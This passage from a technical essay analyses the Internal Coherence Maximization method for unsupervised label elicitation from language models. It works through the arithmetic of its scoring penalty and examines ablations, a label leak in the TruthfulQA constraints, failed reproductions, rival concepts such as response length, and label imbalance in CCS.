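The temperature starts at 10. If the logarithm in its formula is natural, it falls to about 1.8 after 100 iterations and is still about 1 after 10,000, so the stated minimum of 0.01 never matters in practice. The search is still strict because α multiplies every change in mutual predictability. A drop of 0.1 nats lowers the score by 5 points. The search accepts such a drop 61% of the time at the start and 6% after 100 iterations. This fits the reason Wen and colleagues give for lowering α, that large values can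 make the search reject new labels too often.

The search is also slow. Shrivastava and colleagues note that each iteration rescores every label already in the set, so the total work grows with the square of the number of labels. Labeling 256 statements with Llama 3.1 70B took them hours on four H200 processors.

### The penalty on 50 comparisons

Fifty comparisons, each stated in both orders, give 100 statements. Under Laplace's rule, labeling them all true gives a mutual predictability of about −1.0, compared with about −10.5 for a concept where the model predicts each label with probability 0.9. The all-true labeling violates all 50 negation pairs, so its penalty is 100, while the concept violates none.

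| α | U for all-true | U for the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −150 | −527 |
| 30 | −130 | −316 |
| 20 | −120 | −211 |
| 10 | −110 | −105 |

All-true wins at every value of α that Wen and colleagues mention. The concept wins only if α is below about 10.5.

The penalty helps a little. Let N be the number of statements and ℓ the average loss in nats per label under the concept. All-true loses about α + N points and the concept loses αNℓ, so the concept scores higher when ℓ is less than 1/N + 1/α. With 100 statements and α = 50, the model has to predict the concept's labels with probability above 0.970, compared with 0.990 without the penalty. For larger datasets, the threshold approaches 0.980 instead of 1, because the penalty grows with the dataset.

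Laplace's rule ignores what the statements mean, which favors the constant labeling. The penalty is also too small to rule out the constant under the previous section's predictor, which combines label frequency with knowledge of the subject. If that knowledge alone gives the right label with probability 0.9, all-true still scores higher, at about −318 compared with about −537 for the correct labeling.

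These figures follow the published formula, which adds up the log-probabilities. If a program averaged them instead, all-true would score about −100 and the concept about −5, so the penalty would be ample.

The reported iteration counts are easier to explain if P is an average than if it is a sum. Under the sum, every new label adds a negative term to P. A label predicted with probability 0.9 lowers the score by 5.3 points if it doesn't change how predictable the other labels are, and after 100 iterations the search would accept it only about 5% of the time. Yet Wen and colleagues needed only two to four iterations per label on sets of 128 statements. The sum can still account for this if each new label makes the existing ones slightly more predictable. With 50 labels already in place, a gain of about 0.002 nats on each would offset the drop. The iteration counts therefore don't establish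 whether the experiments used the sum or the average.

### Why ICM repairs contradictions as well

Wen and colleagues report that maximizing U still left substantial inconsistencies in the labels, so they added the repair step. Inconsistencies can remain because, at α = 50, a contradiction in a single pair lowers U by the same amount as losing 0.04 nats of predictability. Raising the probability of one label from 0.90 to 0.94 adds more than that, so the search can increase U by introducing a contradiction.

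Correcting one of the 50 pairs in the all-true labeling introduces one False label, which under Laplace's rule reduces mutual predictability from −1.0 to −6.6. This lowers the score by 280 points and removes only 2 points of penalty. If mutual predictability is averaged instead of summed, the correction still lowers the score slightly, because it loses 2.8 points and removes 2 points of penalty. However, a search at the temperatures above would often accept that loss, and the third correction would already raise the score.

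Repair also lets the search change two labels at once. Suppose it has wrongly labeled "lying is more harmless than honesty" True, and the model then predicts True for "honesty is more harmless than lying". The second label is right but contradicts the first, so a search that could only accept or reject the new label might reject it. ICM repairs the pair before deciding whether to accept the result, so it can keep the correct new label and change the wrong old one.

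If the search always carries out the repair, a finished labeling in which both members of each pair have labels cannot be constant. Wen and colleagues describe the search this way in their text, but their pseudocode also compares the score before and after the repair, apparently so that the search keeps a repair only if the score rises. In the example above, the repair lowers the score by 278 points, so that condition would block it and leave the all-true labeling in place.

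Step 5 has a similar problem, because a repair can succeed and still not last. Suppose all 8 initial labels are True and come from different pairs, so they contradict nothing. If the search then adds the partner of one of these statements, labeled False, U falls by about 157 points under the frequency-only predictor and the published sum, and the search will almost certainly reject the addition. It could go on labeling one statement from each pair True and never complete a pair. However, a real model would also use the content of the statements, and eight identical random labels are unlikely (1 chance in 128).

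The variant for larger datasets avoids these difficulties because it never computes U. It starts by repairing the model's own labels for the whole dataset, then repairs each part again whenever it relabels that part. It has no penalty and no accept-or-reject step, so the constraints affect the labels only through repair, which is unconditional. Wen and colleagues used this variant for the reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet.

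### When label frequency stops helping

Enforcing negation pairs removes the advantage of common labels. Each pair has one True and one False, so if every statement belongs to exactly one pair, half of the labels are True in every allowed labeling. A predictor that only counts labels therefore gives all these labelings the same score, which is −70.3 for 50 pairs.

Only the content of the statements can then separate the surviving labelings. If the model predicts each of a concept's labels with probability 0.9, reversing one pair lowers the probability of two labels from 0.9 to 0.1. This reduces the log-probability by 4.4 nats, or the score by 220 points at α = 50. Mixed labelings, which the constraints alone could not exclude, therefore score much lower.

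Neither objective is enough alone. The easiest pattern to predict may be "always True" without the constraints, but adding them means a labeling has to follow some pattern in the statements to score well.

Shrivastava and colleagues get a similar effect with a simpler method, *bootstrapping*, which uses the model's predictions from one round as examples in the next. They choose the examples so that half are labeled True and half False, which leaves the model no majority label to copy. The method doesn't force the predictions to be balanced, so the final labels could still all be the same.

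Pairs also introduce a shortcut. When the model predicts one statement's label, the prompt may contain the other member of the pair with its label. A model that detects that the two statements are opposites can infer the missing label without evaluating either one. This shortcut works equally well for every surviving labeling, including those that are wrong about every comparison, so it shrinks the differences between their scores. Suppose the partner's label provides odds of 99 to 1 in favor of the opposite label, and the content provides odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the correct one. Reversing a pair then lowers the score by only 0.17 nats, or about 9 points, instead of 220. The correct labeling still ranks first, but by a much smaller margin. The variant for larger datasets doesn't have this shortcut, because it keeps both members of a pair in the same part of the data and trains the predicting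 model on the other parts.

### Why mutual exclusion leaves the problem in place

The argument from frequency fails for mutual exclusion. Suppose there are 25 math problems with four solutions each. The four solutions to each problem end in different numbers, and one of them is right. The rule that two different answers cannot both be true allows every label to be False. The all-false labeling has no contradictions to penalize or repair, and it is as predictable as the all-true labeling was. With α = 50, it scores about −50, while the correct labeling, with each label predicted at probability 0.9, again scores −527.

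Frequency also pushes the search toward the all-false labeling, because under Laplace's rule every solution the search marks as right makes the labels harder to predict. A model that is good at checking solutions could outweigh this, but without help from the constraints.

An exactly-one constraint removes the bias, even though only a quarter of the labels are then True. Every surviving labeling has exactly 25 True labels, so a predictor that only counts True labels gives these labelings the same score. Negation pairs also remove the bias, because they too fix the number of True labels.

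But if we add negation pairs to the math data by matching each claim that a solution is correct with a claim that it is incorrect, a labeling can still mark every "correct" claim False and every "incorrect" claim True, so that every solution counts as wrong. This labeling isn't constant, yet a model could predict it from one word in each claim without checking any mathematics.

Comparisons can have the same weakness, depending on how someone writes the second order. In the Alpaca format, each item shows Response A and Response B, followed by the claim that Response A is more helpful and harmless. There are two logically equivalent ways to state the reverse. One changes the claim to "Response B is more helpful and harmless than Response A". The rule "claims that put Response A first are True" then satisfies every constraint. The other swaps the two responses and leaves the claim unchanged.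 Always favoring Response A would then make both statements True, which the negation pair forbids.

### Choosing between a labeling and its flip

A labeling and its flip satisfy the negation pairs equally well, and a predictor that only counts labels scores them the same. Any difference in U between them must therefore come from how the model connects the words "True" and "False" with the content of the statements.

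CCS has no such connection in its training objective, so someone has to choose its direction afterwards. Wen and colleagues evaluated CCS using the more accurate direction and the model's best layer, but it still reached only 67% on GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca, compared with 77%, 91% and 68% for ICM. The better of two opposite directions always scores at least 50%, so the Alpaca probe was barely above the minimum and would not have been useful even with its direction settled.

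In ICM, the wording of the statements can favor one of the tied labelings. For example, the intended labeling has an advantage if the meaning the model has learned for "harmless" makes True more likely than False after the claim that honesty is more harmless than lying.

That advantage can vanish when the prompt contains many reversed labels. Suppose a model starts with odds of a million to one that the labels have their usual meaning rather than the reversed one. Suppose also that each label has probability 0.9 under the hypothesis it supports and 0.1 under the other. Each reversed label then multiplies the odds of reversal by 9, so seven of them outweigh the initial odds. When ICM scores each label in the flip of a 100-statement labeling, the prompt contains the other 99 reversed labels. A model that updated in this way would put almost all its probability on reversal and give the remaining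 label a probability of about 0.9, as it would for the intended labeling, so both labelings would score about −10.5.

Qiu and colleagues' joint score would still be about 13.8 nats lower for the flipped labeling than for the intended one, because it includes the low initial probability of a reversal. Mutual predictability favors the intended labeling only to the extent that the model fails to learn the reversed meaning from examples.

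This resistance seems to vary between models. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tested models by giving them classification examples with some or all of the labels reversed. Small models mostly kept to the labels' usual meaning, while large ones could follow the reversal. Instruction tuning made models rely more on the usual meaning. ICM is meant for very capable models and normally uses pretrained ones without instruction tuning, so both findings suggest that word meaning may be a weak tie-breaker for the models ICM is meant for. However, the models tested are several generations old, and the study measured predictions on new items, not the score of a whole labeling.

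The intended labeling and its flip would score equally only if the model adapted almost perfectly to the reversed labels. If it predicted them with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9, the flip would score −35.7, which at α = 50 would put it about 1,250 points behind the intended labeling.

The search may also favor the right direction. It begins with a few random labels, which on average don't favor either direction, so the model has to rely on what the words mean. Shrivastava and colleagues tested prompts of this kind and found that examples with random labels, half True and half False, closed 53–93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labeled ones. On Alpaca, one example with a random label came within a percentage point of correctly labeled examples. Because the labels were random, the model must have used the wording of the task to find the right direction.

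After that, the early labels tend to fix the direction. To get from a labeling to its flip, the search must reverse pairs one after another, and the first reversal lowers the score by 220 points in the example above. A search that has settled on the intended direction is therefore unlikely to leave it, but one that has settled on the reversed direction may also be stuck. About 3.5% of the time, at least 7 of 8 random labels will be wrong. Random labels are also a much weaker test than consistently reversed ones, which do give the model evidence that it should reverse its answers. In the closest test of ICM, runs began with entirely wrong labels, and accuracy fell only moderately.

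Searches can also go wrong without flipping the labels. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 statements. A flip would have taken it to about 25%. The 46% is closer to what we would expect from constant labels, or from labels that follow something unrelated to helpfulness and harmlessness.

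### Rival concepts

Labels that follow an unrelated pattern can satisfy the constraints perfectly. One example is the rule "the longer answer is better". If two responses differ in length, exactly one is longer, so the two orders of the comparison get opposite labels, and half of all labels are True. The rule also satisfies transitivity, because sorting responses by length gives a ranking.

The same is true of any rule that gives each response a score without ties and prefers the higher one. The score could measure politeness, technical vocabulary or agreement with the user. Neither more comparisons nor better consistency checks would exclude such a rule, because its answers are always consistent.

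A rival concept can even score higher on mutual predictability than the intended one. Length is easy to judge from the text, while helpfulness often isn't. If a model assigned a probability of 0.99 to each label based on length and 0.9 to each label based on helpfulness, the length labels would score about −50 and the helpfulness labels about −527. A rival that often agrees with the intended concept is also hard to notice. If the longer response were better in 70% of pairs, labeling by length would be 70% accurate and perfectly consistent.

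The claim is about helpfulness, not length, but this wording has the same limitation as the words "True" and "False". Given 99 labels that follow length, a capable model may infer that length determines the label, regardless of the claim's wording. The wording probably has the most influence at the start of a search, when the labels don't yet follow any pattern.

Canavan and colleagues tested how well methods of this kind resist rival concepts. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM. Shrivastava and colleagues, whose team included all five of these researchers, had found the two methods similarly accurate.

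In one experiment, each GSM8K problem had one correct and one incorrect solution. The researchers chose one at random and gave it an extra feature, such as a character in the prompt who agreed with it. Like correctness, the feature therefore marked exactly one solution per problem, but the two were unrelated. The character's agreement lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of verb tense by less than 2. All three features mark exactly one solution per problem, so the logical constraints cannot explain the difference. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the character's agreement was more salient to the model.

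They also varied the question while keeping the statements the same. The LIAR dataset labels political statements for factual accuracy and for political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's labels matched leaning better than accuracy. This was still true when the prompt asked about factual accuracy, including for bootstrapping, except for one method that combined many probes.

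The wording had more effect on bootstrapping in another dataset. For news comments that could be toxic, sexually explicit or both, the labels from every method except bootstrapping matched toxicity about as well as explicitness or better, even when the prompt asked about explicitness. Prompt wording can therefore steer bootstrapping, the closest relative of ICM tested, but not dependably.

We can add a constraint to exclude a rival that someone has thought of. To rule out length, we could add a padded version of each response that says the same thing in more words, and require it to get the same label as the original in every comparison. The length rule would break this constraint whenever padding made the shorter response the longer one. But the constraint assumes that padding doesn't make a response less helpful, which may be false. It also doesn't rule out politeness or agreement with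 the user, and Canavan and colleagues are most concerned about features that people cannot detect at all.

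## What happened when experimenters removed or changed the constraints?

An *ablation* is an experiment that removes part of a method to see how much the results depend on it. Wen and colleagues ran ICM without its logical constraints. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the constraints in some of their methods and dropped the explicit search for mutually predictable labels. The two teams reached different views about which part contributes most to the results.

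### ICM without the constraints

Wen and colleagues used pretrained Llama 3.1 models for their main experiments, the 8B version for GSM8K and the 70B version for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. The table gives percent accuracy on separate test statements.

| Method | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model with no examples or training | about 48 | about 60 | about 50 |
| CCS probe | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 |
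| Training on labels from GPT-4o | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| Training on ICM labels | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |
| Training on the answer key (human judgments for Alpaca) | 78.1 | 92.0 | 65.5 |

With the constraints in place, ICM came within about a point of the answer key on GSM8K and TruthfulQA and beat the human judgments on Alpaca.

When experimenters removed the constraints, the search almost always gave every statement the same label on Alpaca but rarely did so on TruthfulQA, where the results were only moderately worse.

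This difference fits the earlier calculation for 100 statements, half of them true, in which the correct labels beat the constant ones only if the content alone gave the right label with probability above 0.935. Test accuracy is not the same quantity, but 91% on TruthfulQA and 68% on Alpaca suggest that the model has much less information for judging which response is more helpful and harmless.

ICM uses the constraints to penalize contradictions, trigger repairs and decide which statements to label next. Wen and colleagues do not report removing these uses one at a time, so the ablation does not show which one prevents the collapse. The penalty alone left many inconsistencies, so the repairs probably matter most on Alpaca.

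"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" also compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. The ICM labels always worked substantially better as examples in a prompt. The paper suggests that they may fit the model's own understanding of the task more closely. Consistency could also explain some of the gap, since reversing a random quarter of the labels in complete negation pairs, without regard to pairing, makes about 37.5% of the pairs contradictory.

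The most ambitious use of ICM, training reward models, also does not show how much the constraints contribute. A Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons without human labels did 6% better on average than one trained on 512 human labels, but worse than one trained on 5,000 human labels. The experiment used the ICM variant for larger datasets, in which the constraints act only through repair, and did not include a matching run without repair.

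### The leak in the TruthfulQA constraint

The TruthfulQA result is harder to interpret because the constraint contained information about the right answers. The ICM paper gives the rule that two different answers to a question cannot both be true. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the experiments instead required two answers to the same question to get the same label if their labels in the answer key match, and opposite labels if they don't.

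This rule specifies whether each pair of answers to a question must have equal or opposite labels, so the answers form one connected component. Two labelings of each question satisfy the rule, the correct one and the one with every label reversed.

One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government. Four of the answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and the correct label for all four is false. The stated rule allows five labelings of these answers, either all false or exactly one true. The rule that uses the answer key allows only all-true and all-false. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the four answers obviously contradict one another, so all-true labels may be hard for a model to predict. Mutual predictability would then favor the correct all-false labeling.

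The leak could be large. If each question had five answers, the 2,560 training statements would cover 512 questions. The stated rule would leave six possible labelings per question. The other rule would leave only two, so getting one answer right would settle the other four. If a model had a 70% chance of judging each answer correctly, independently of the others, and chose whichever of the two labelings matched most of its judgments, it would label all five answers correctly 84% of the time.

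Wen and colleagues were suspicious of how good their results looked, so as one check they copied the data into a new file without the labels and ran ICM again. That check would detect a program that read the labels directly, but it would miss this leak if the file still recorded which answers had to match.

Removing the constraint on TruthfulQA should also remove the leak, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect the missing label information rather than the missing consistency. The run without constraints is the cleaner test of mutual predictability, and its results were only moderately worse. This is some of the best evidence that mutual predictability can produce good labels with little help from the constraints, at least when the model has learned the subject well.

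### Starting from wrong labels

Wen and colleagues also tested whether ICM depends on good initial labels. Using Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, they started the search with correct, random or entirely wrong labels, then used the final labels as examples in a prompt. Random initial labels gave about the same average test accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variation. Entirely wrong labels lowered accuracy moderately.

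A search that starts with only wrong labels already has a small part of the flipped labeling. If it had completed the flip, test accuracy would probably have fallen below 50%, although reversed examples may only partly affect a small model. The drop was moderate, so the search probably corrected most of its early mistakes.

If the experiment used the rule that depends on the answer key, the constraints cannot have restored the right direction. Constraints that require two labels to be equal or opposite still hold when every label is reversed, so the correction must have come from what the model associates with the word "True". The constraints would still have made the correction easier, because correcting one answer corrects every other answer to the same question.

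With 8 random labels, all 8 start out wrong in one run out of 256 on average. The experiment covers one model and one dataset, the one with the leak.

### The comparison with CCS

CCS uses negation pairs but has no counterpart to ICM's mutual predictability. It scored lower than ICM by 10 points on GSM8K, 28 on TruthfulQA and 15 on Alpaca, even though Wen and colleagues scored CCS with its better direction and best layer. These gaps might seem to measure what mutual predictability adds.

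Part of the gap between CCS and ICM may come from fine-tuning, because the ICM labels are used to fine-tune the model itself, while CCS only fits a linear probe to fixed activations. The TruthfulQA gap is the largest and the least reliable, because ICM benefited from the leak.

Shrivastava and colleagues report a closer comparison, in which both methods train probes. On a few datasets, a probe inspired by mutual predictability did about as well as CCS, and often nearly as well as a probe trained on correct labels. They suggest that both methods work in much the same way, by looking for a probe that places statements far from the boundary between true and false. CCS does this through the confidence term in its objective.

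Simple unsupervised methods do well on these easy datasets, which left little room for either method to beat the other. Still, the result suggests that a preference for predictable labels is not enough to explain ICM's lead over CCS.

### Simple methods with constraints

Shrivastava and colleagues built several simple methods from parts of ICM, leaving out the mutual predictability score. One starts with *zero-shot* predictions, where the model judges each statement without seeing any labeled examples, and then repairs them to satisfy the constraints.

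On comparisons, repair removes contradictions and also cancels a model's general preference for "True", because it gives that label only to the higher-scoring claim in each pair. A model that answers "True" to everything is right half the time on such pairs, but its scores may still rank the two responses correctly in most of them.

On Alpaca and GSM8K, fine-tuning on repaired zero-shot labels worked almost as well as fine-tuning on correct labels. It fell short on TruthfulQA, even though Shrivastava and colleagues used the leaking rule there to keep their results comparable. So the constraints and the model's separate judgments were nearly enough to replace correct labels on two of the three datasets.

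However, this method did not completely exclude mutual predictability, because the model was fine-tuned in rounds. It labeled 512 statements, trained on those labels, and then labeled the next 512 with its updated weights. Later labels therefore had to be predictable from earlier ones, much as in the ICM variant for larger datasets. When the researchers instead fixed all the repaired zero-shot labels in advance, results on small training sets were significantly worse.

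The other simple methods put labeled examples in the prompt. Some used random labels, and others used bootstrapping. Their value varied by dataset.

| Dataset | Examples with random labels | Bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | within 1 point of correct labels, with a single example | little further gain |
| GSM8K | about 10 points above zero-shot, with a ceiling of about 61%, against 68% for correct labels | took at least two rounds to help much |
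| TruthfulQA | about 13 points above zero-shot | each round moved closer to correct labels |
| Author gender | significantly worse than zero-shot | one round matched correct labels |

On the three main datasets, bootstrapping and repair together closed 83–100% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correct labels, compared with 53–93% for random labels alone. With fine-tuning, they closed 91–99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on correct labels, compared with 62–96% for random labels alone. The researchers also tried using only the most confident predictions as examples, to mimic a search that labels easy statements first. This helped on TruthfulQA after one round but added little after more rounds.

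These results come from training sets of roughly 2,000 statements. With about 30,000 statements, training on correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another 10 points, while the simple methods mostly either didn't improve or fell to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at that size.

They also took ICM's scores from the original paper instead of running ICM under their own conditions. The original prompts ended in a space, after which Llama models tend to predict numbers instead of words. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and improved accuracy with random examples by more. ICM might also have scored higher without the space, so small differences between ICM and the simple methods are weak evidence that one is better.

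### Failed attempts to reproduce ICM

Shrivastava and colleagues tried running ICM with the official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. On the author-gender task, it reached about 65% and gradually fell to about 60%. Zero-shot prompting reached about 75% on the author-gender task in their tests, although with a better prompt.

The original team confirmed that the settings matched the paper's, and other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues about similar problems. Reporting the peak accuracy would have been unfair, because someone without correct labels cannot know when to stop.

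One of the two earlier explanations for the drop in accuracy on Alpaca, that the labels became nearly constant, is possible only if many pairs were incomplete or contradictory. If few were, the search must have followed something unrelated to helpfulness and harmlessness. The accuracy curve alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but the share of True labels at each step would help.

Wen and colleagues say that one of their coauthors independently reproduced the findings on the pretrained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, using different code. This makes a problem in the released code or its prompts more plausible, but the outside attempts did not isolate the cause.

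### Moral judgments with few usable constraints

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". They used four pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced moral judgments, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model.

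Alizadeh and colleagues describe the constraints only through the usual example, that "A better than B" and "B better than A" cannot both hold. They state no rule for Norm Bank, where most claims are not comparisons. The full collection of about 1.7 million judgments includes statements in logical pairs, but the study used a random sample of 2,024. Even if every statement in the collection had exactly one partner, the sample would contain about one complete pair on average. Unless the researchers kept pairs together, ICM had almost no constraints on this dataset.

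The experimenters report no collapse to constant labels. If the constraints really were almost absent, this result resembles the TruthfulQA ablation, in which mutual predictability did reasonably well on its own.

The ETHICS benchmark has separate tasks for different kinds of moral reasoning. On everyday moral judgments, Mistral 7B went from 67% zero-shot to 96% with ICM. A constant labeling could reach 96% only if nearly all the statements had the same correct label. The utilitarian task asks which of two experiences is more pleasant, so a comparison rule suits it naturally. It was also the hardest task, with ICM reaching 60% for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and 82% for Llama 3.1 70B. Alizadeh and colleagues give an example that shows one order of the comparison. If the data lacked the reverse order, the rule had no pairs to constrain.

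The test of social bias could miss a collapse into constant labels. It combines 38 human rights with 213 identities, giving 8,094 statements that a particular group has, or should have, a particular right. Failing to affirm the right counts as an error. The average error rate was 11.97% for the pretrained models, 9.85% for the chat versions and 4.1% for ICM. But labeling every statement True would give an error rate of zero, so a drift toward that labeling would look like reduced bias. The lower error rate may still be a real improvement, but the test would need some false statements to tell the two apart.

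### Which part matters more?

Wen and colleagues call mutual predictability the most important part of ICM because removing the constraints often leaves the best accuracy unchanged. Removing them mainly makes the results more variable, since more runs end in constant labels. Wen and colleagues add that mutual predictability probably enforces complex relations between labels that simple logical rules miss. Qiu and colleagues go further and define ICM in their theoretical account as a search for mutual predictability alone.

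Fabien Roger, a coauthor of the follow-up experiments, came to doubt that mutual predictability contributes much to ICM. Shrivastava and colleagues say bootstrapping and logical consistency are the most useful parts of ICM. They acknowledge that bootstrapping may rely indirectly on mutual predictability, since each new label depends on the labels already in the prompt.

The two positions can both be true because they partly concern different questions. The ablation shows that a search for predictable labels can succeed without constraints, at least in its best runs, and the results from the simple methods show that such an explicit search is often unnecessary.

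Judging a method by its best runs is also generous, because picking them out requires correct labels, which the intended user doesn't have. If a method gives excellent labels in half of its runs and constant labels in the rest, constraints that prevent the constant labels help that user a great deal. These constraints would have been essential on Alpaca, where the search without them almost always collapsed.

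To separate the two contributions, we would want results for all four combinations of constraints and predictability.

| | No search for predictable labels | Search for predictable labels |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | zero-shot predictions, tested by both teams | ICM without consistency, tested by Wen and colleagues |
| Constraints | repaired zero-shot predictions, tested by Shrivastava and colleagues | full ICM, tested by Wen and colleagues |

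The results come from different prompts and training procedures, so we cannot subtract one from another. Bootstrapping falls between the two columns. Even a complete set of results might not let us assign each part a fixed share of the improvement. If a dataset needs both parts, removing either one ruins the labels, so each appears to account for the whole improvement.

I think the answer varies with the dataset. On Alpaca, repair and a rough idea of the task are almost enough, and predictability without constraints fails. On TruthfulQA, repaired zero-shot labels fall short and predictability seems to contribute more, although the leak makes it unclear how much it contributes.

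### Unbalanced math data

The datasets in these experiments were approximately balanced between true and false. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in GSM8K training sets from 0% to 100%, using Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how well each method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones in a test set.

Negation pairs do not prevent this kind of imbalance. Half of the statements in CCS are always true, but "Yes" may still be the right ending for every question. In that case, every statement ending in "Yes" is true and every statement ending in "No" is false. When CCS subtracts each group's average to remove the effect of the final word, it also removes the average difference between true and false statements.

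*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* gives an example with three questions, where the correct answer to only one is "Yes". Even a probe that points exactly in the direction of truth gets one of the three wrong after the averages are subtracted. In experiments, CCS's performance fell considerably once the label split reached 20–80 on IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, and 10–90 on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

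The GSM8K results only partly match this explanation. When every training solution was correct, CCS and a method based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activation differences vary most, both did significantly worse than with balanced data. When every training solution was incorrect, both did as well as with balanced data or better. Canavan and colleagues describe this as surprising. One possible explanation, which the experiment does not test, is that incorrect solutions vary more in how obviously wrong they are, which would leave some information about truth after the subtraction.

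The measure they used can also miss poor True and False labels, because it depends only on how a probe ranks solutions. For a given probe, subtracting the averages shifts every test score by the same amount, which can put many solutions on the wrong side of the boundary without changing their ranking. If "yes" is the correct answer to every training question, the subtraction also rules out the correct labeling, because it prevents a linear probe from labeling them all "yes".

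### Consistent labels for the wrong feature

In the GSM8K experiment from the previous section, a professor character's agreement misled most of the methods. The logical constraints available to Canavan and colleagues would not have prevented this, because labels that always followed the professor would be consistent even though only about half of them would be correct.

They also tried to reduce the influence of features like this by sorting the activations into clusters before normalizing them. This did not appreciably help CCS or PCA.

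The LIAR dataset of political statements offers even fewer constraints, because its statements have no logical links to one another. Only the negation pair within each CCS question applies, and it holds whether the label means "factually correct" or "left-wing". Even a probe trained with correct labels on an easy task (deciding which of two numbers is larger) was among the methods that tracked political leaning when the question was about factual correctness.

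The exception was a group of methods that combine many PCA probes. One version adds probes one at a time and reverses any that disagree with the current combination on at least half of the examples. Combining probes did not solve the corresponding problem on news comments.

*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a further experiment that mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims that have no objectively correct answer. Ideally, a method would give confident scores to the math and intermediate scores to the politics. Bootstrapping ended up labeling all the politically liberal answers correct. Some purely unsupervised methods, including CCS, instead learned to separate the math from the politics.

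An extra constraint would have helped with only one of these failures. A labeling that separates math from politics gives both solutions to a math problem the same label, so requiring exactly one solution to each problem to be labeled true would rule it out. But labeling every liberal answer true and every conservative answer false would still satisfy a rule that opposing answers to the same political question get opposite labels.
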